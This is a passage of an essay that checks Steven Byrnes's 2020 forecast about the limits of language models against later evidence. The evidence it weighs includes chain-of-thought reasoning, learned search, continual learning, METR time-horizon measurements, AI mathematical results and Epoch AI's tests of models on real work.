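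Byrnes describes the human method as a search through generative models. Each model is a small piece of knowledge that predicts what a person will perceive if some idea applies, and people understand things by finding a combination that fits. Someone who hears about a "banana blanket" tries a few combinations and probably settles on a blanket with pictures of bananas. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" don't fit together because they make contradictory predictions. Byrnes thinks planning works the same way. To get a book into a nearly full bag, a person searches for an arrangement in which the book ends up inside and nothing tears. If nothing fits at first, the search can continue, which is how someone finally sees a camouflaged animal after staring at a photograph for a minute.

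Byrnes suspected that GPT-3 had learned to imitate this process, but only within the range of its training data. He predicted that the imitation would have three shortcomings. First, it would need far more examples than people do to learn a new concept permanently. A later GPT could learn to use "quantum capacitance", a physics term, by reading many texts that used it, but probably not from one good explanation, and it was even less likely to invent the concept. Second, the number of layers would limit how long the model could think. If its layers reproduced the first tenth of a second of a human search, it could never reach the next tenth. Third, although he was less sure of this, the imitation would fail in strange ways in unusual cases.

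### How the three predictions turned out

The claim that a model's thinking time is capped has held up worst. Suppose a model starts with 27 and repeatedly applies a rule: halve the number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The model has to count the steps until it reaches 1, and the answer is 111. GPT-3 had 96 layers, so if it needed one layer for each step, it could not finish within one forward pass. With a chain of thought, it can write down the intermediate results (82, 41, 124 and so on), so each pass does only a small part of the work.

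A commenter on the essay had already noticed that GPT-3 could answer some questions correctly if the prompt encouraged it to talk them through. Byrnes accepted that this helped to some extent, but he argued that each new pass would need many layers, perhaps 30, to recover the idea the model had just written down, leaving too few to build ideas on top of other ideas.

Models trained to reason at length arrived in 2024, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress on several measures sped up at about that time. The gain may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check. The number of layers still limits how many steps a model can take in a single forward pass, and Qwen3-4B's carry errors are an example of what can go wrong there. Models have nonetheless solved problems that need far more steps than they have layers.

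Byrnes was right that models would fail in odd ways. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. But models can also handle more situations that nobody prepared them for. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 has become much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. In a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it scored 64.9%, compared with 27.6% for its predecessor, and beat most systems built for controlling robots. Odd failures lower a model's score only in the cases where they occur, so it can have them and still match people overall. If the question about the stew is an example, people have odd failures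 too.

The prediction about new concepts is only partly wrong. Models now learn quickly from the input they are given, and GPT-6 Astra worked out the ARC-AGI-3 games in fewer actions than people. In 2020, Byrnes had little doubt that a transformer could quickly adjust its internal activity in response to a text. But he doubted that it could retain what it learned by changing its parameters after so little experience. Most language models still do not change their parameters after training.

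### Whether training could find search

Byrnes also doubted that training would discover an efficient way to search. AlphaZero compares possible continuations because engineers programmed it to. He thought a network that had to learn to do this would use its parallel arithmetic to imitate a computer that works step by step, then run the search on that imitation. This might be a million times less efficient than an ordinary program.

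The writer Gwern, replying in the comments, pointed to TreeQN, a network that builds and explores a tree of possible futures internally without such a penalty. He also argued that the network inside a program like AlphaZero plays strongly on its own, so a larger network could learn to do without the search. Another commenter disputed this. When researchers removed the search from MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, it apparently played Go on a small board worse than a strong amateur-level program. Byrnes then weakened his claim to one much easier to defend, that any particular design will be very inefficient at some kinds of processing.

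The Sokoban agent is the best evidence against Byrnes's original doubt, because it learned to compare routes without a search program to copy. It developed a form of search that suited its layers, whereas Byrnes had assumed that a network would have to reproduce the engineers' algorithm. A network whose design suited the game less well might not have learned to search.

Chess gives Byrnes more support, since Leela still plays far better with its search program, which also guided the training of its network. Language models can get around the problem by sending commands to an ordinary computer, as another of Byrnes's commenters suggested in 2020. GPT-6 Astra did this in one ARC-AGI-3 setup, writing and running search programs. Byrnes had also said that a network combined with other components might succeed where the network alone would not.

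### People may do arithmetic "the dumb way"

One commenter said the argument about inefficiency also applies to people. Multiplying two small tables of numbers takes a computer very few operations, but most people find it much harder than driving a car or recognising a dog. The best training the commenter knew of for mental arithmetic teaches people to imagine moving the beads of an abacus, which uses an ability that evolved for handling objects. People seem to do arithmetic and formal logic "the dumb way", by making the brain imitate a kind of processing it is not built for. The commenter thought this might be true of planning too, but was much less sure.

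Byrnes replied that this is no evidence about the operations the brain relies on. People cannot consciously use their own neurons to multiply, and GPT-3 would also do badly if asked to work through one of its own layers in writing. His reply is sound about the brain's operations, but the comment still weakens the forecast. If people do arithmetic through a clumsy imitation, a machine can match them with a different clumsy imitation. Matching people should be harder for abilities such as vision, where evolution has had much longer to produce an efficient method.

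### Instinctive adders, birds and the Bitter Lesson

Other replies to the forecast don't depend on the details of transformers. Eliezer Yudkowsky's parable *Artificial Addition* (2007) imagines a world in which people add by instinct, without knowing how. Their calculators store sums that experts have typed in, and give an error message for 200 + 200. Philosophers say that the machines only simulate addition. Specialists think a machine that adds as well as a twelve-year-old is at least a century away. Some want to store more facts, and others want to let the machine read the Web, copy evolution or wait for computers as powerful as the brain, but nobody tries to find out what addition is.

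The parable shows how easily people mistake their own ignorance for a limit on machines. The specialists know of no other way to add, so they conclude that the problem is very hard, although a simple circuit would solve it. The circuit would only have to compute the same function as the human instinct, without copying how the instinct works. Marr would call this agreement at the computational level.

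It does not show that any particular substitute for a human method will work. Later events have also partly contradicted a lesson Yudkowsky draws. He mocks the idea of training neural networks to do arithmetic without understanding how they do it, but GPT-J and Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to add this way, and researchers worked out part of the method only afterwards. Still, ordinary calculators, whose designers did understand addition, remain far more reliable on long sums.

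Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, compared brains with birds in his 2021 essay *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. Evolution tends to produce complicated, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would work. The intricacy of a bird's wing was therefore little evidence that flying machines would be hard to build, and the intricacy of the brain is little evidence about AI. Aeroplanes needed light, powerful engines more than feathers, and Kokotajlo thinks computing power may play a similar part in AI. His argument removes one reason to expect failure, but it does not show that AI will succeed. Planes also outperform birds only at some tasks, and they cannot land on a branch, for example.

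In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton similarly concluded from the history of AI that general methods that use growing computing power, chiefly search and learning, have repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the disappointment of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game.

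Byrnes agrees with Sutton that the best solution to a problem may well be a general method with a lot of computing power, but warns that it does not follow that every general method will solve every problem if it has enough. The simplest kind of neural network, for example, cannot do what a transformer does, however large it is. Sutton's history therefore gives good reason to doubt that machines need human methods, but weaker reason to think that transformers are sufficient.

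### Learning from little, and keeping it

The strongest remaining version of the forecast is about learning. People learn from relatively little experience and keep learning for decades, while a language model learns from an enormous amount of text and then mostly stops. If neither more training text nor better notes can make up for this difference, models should fall short on work that depends on new and lasting understanding.

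People are far more data-efficient than AI systems, meaning that they learn more from a given amount of experience. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million in 20 years. A training text of ten trillion tokens is more than 40,000 times as long. The comparison leaves out everything people see and do, and whatever evolution built into the brain, but these probably don't explain the whole difference.

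Low data efficiency matters less when there is plenty of data. A model has to be trained only once, and millions of people can then use copies of it. Sceptics answered in 2025 that important work constantly involves situations with few precedents. Some pointed to ARC-AGI-2, on which the best systems then scored below 30%. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* put GPT-6 Astra at 95% in September 2026. Practice on similar puzzles probably explains some of the gain, but this example no longer supports the sceptics.

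*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, and holds that people are still better at it than AI. A model normally starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones, unless its developer has added a way to store them.

*You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that no set of stored notes would turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, because the expert has spent 20 years acquiring new ways to think. Byrnes also denies that a model could learn to learn in this way by imitating people. Suppose a transformer is trained to imitate another network as it improves at a video game over a million rounds of practice. Once the transformer's parameters are fixed, it would have to reproduce the effects of a million changes to the other network's parameters using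 only its internal activity. Byrnes thinks this is impossible in practice.

Byrnes illustrates the problem with linear algebra, the branch of mathematics that deals with matrices. Suppose someone trained a language model on text without any linear algebra or anything that depends on it, and then gave it several textbooks on the subject. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. To understand eigenvectors, it must already understand how to multiply matrices, and before that what a matrix is. It has to go through all these stages again in each forward pass, with a limited number of layers. A student would also be lost at first, but after some weeks her brain would have changed and the same sentences would make sense to her.

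A critic in the comments replied that the model could write explanations for its own use. A late layer in one forward pass can affect the early layers of the next through the token it produces. If the model writes a clear enough explanation of a matrix, its early layers might process the concept right away, leaving the later layers free to work on eigenvectors. Reinforcement learning could reward useful notes and train the model to detect its own misunderstandings. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain clear explanations, and that the model's notes would just add more of the same.

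The disagreement is about whether an explanation can be short and clear enough for a model to absorb in a few layers, and nobody has run the experiment that would settle it. The models' success at ARC-AGI-3 is a weak substitute for that experiment, because each game has only a few new rules, while linear algebra has many concepts that build on one another.

The critic also doubts that AI needs to learn so much new material, since training has already covered most existing fields. Others are working on changing the parameters directly. One commenter cites a method Sakana AI published in February 2026, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small adjustment to the language model. Byrnes does not count this as the kind of continual learning he means, which must be able to build on itself indefinitely. His argument also allows for a different kind of system. He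 warns readers not to conclude from the essay that language models are stupid or cannot lead to superintelligence.

Scott Alexander considers what would follow if language models did need to be replaced. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Alexander, 2026), he estimates the wait for a breakthrough as important as the transformer using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that things tend to last about as long again as they have lasted so far. If *a* years have passed since the last breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than *t* further years is

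P(wait > *t*) = *a* / (*a* + *t*)

The transformer appeared nine years earlier, so Alexander estimates an even chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three, since the chance of no such advance in three years is 9 / (9 + 3) = 0.75. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he gets a 25% chance within about five years. These estimates are very rough because each rests on one interval and on his choice of which advances to count. Still, they show that "language models can't do this" is a poor reason to expect a long delay. Alexander adds that companies already have the computing power to scale up a new design quickly.

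### Tasks that take people hours

METR's time horizons measure how far models have come on longer work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, define a model's horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. They timed people with relevant expertise, tested models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each model's results. It can be written as

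P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success declines on longer tasks. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although the second figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected that growth to slow in 2026 or 2027. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that horizons were still growing about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached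 up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

These results refute any forecast that put the limit at tasks of a few minutes or hours. They are weaker evidence against the argument about lasting learning. Byrnes notes that one well-known training set has two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a century to read without sleep. He thinks someone who had read it all could do METR's eight-hour tasks without learning anything new. A better test would be a project in an unfamiliar field that takes people months because they have to learn the field first.

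The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. *Against the METR graph* (Witkin) points out that a program can score all of them, that none involves working with or against others, and that mistakes have serious consequences in only a few. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's figures with data that OpenAI and Google have released on their own AI use, and finds that the tasks AI completes in practice are much shorter than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success also grew much more slowly than forecast.

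AI progress shows little sign yet of stopping altogether. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises METR's examination of Anthropic's internal data, which took more than two months. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its research. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful from the published report, so outsiders cannot check it.

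### Proofs and office work

In 2026, AI models without human methods solved problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. Mathematics depends on abstraction and long chains of reasoning, so it would seem to be a field where such models should struggle. By July, the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force was highly unlikely to have found it. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and the proof also settled two other central conjectures.

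The forecast was wrong about proving theorems, but a narrower version, about producing new concepts, may still hold. In March, Byrnes wrote that mathematicians seemed to agree that language models had not yet produced useful new concepts. The later results do not by themselves show whether this has changed, because a proof or counterexample can come from a new idea or from an untried combination of known ones. If mathematicians found concepts in these results that they could use elsewhere, that would count against Byrnes. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, argued in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

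Models do less well at some work that sounds easier. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks from its own research. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when graded by hand against that standard, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings.

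Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI at work, reached a similar conclusion in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks its weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors.

The argument about lasting learning would predict Epoch AI's result. An employee has spent months learning what colleagues consider a good question or an important result, while a model starts each task without that experience. But the models may also fall short because their training mostly rewarded answers that a program can check, which would teach them little about which findings matter. Epoch AI could compare these explanations by giving a model a year of its staff's drafts, corrections and comments before the same tasks. If the model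 then met the standard, its earlier failure would have come from lacking information that notes can supply. If it still fell short, the cause could be its original training or the limit that Byrnes describes. Researchers would have to update the model's parameters using the same material to find out which.
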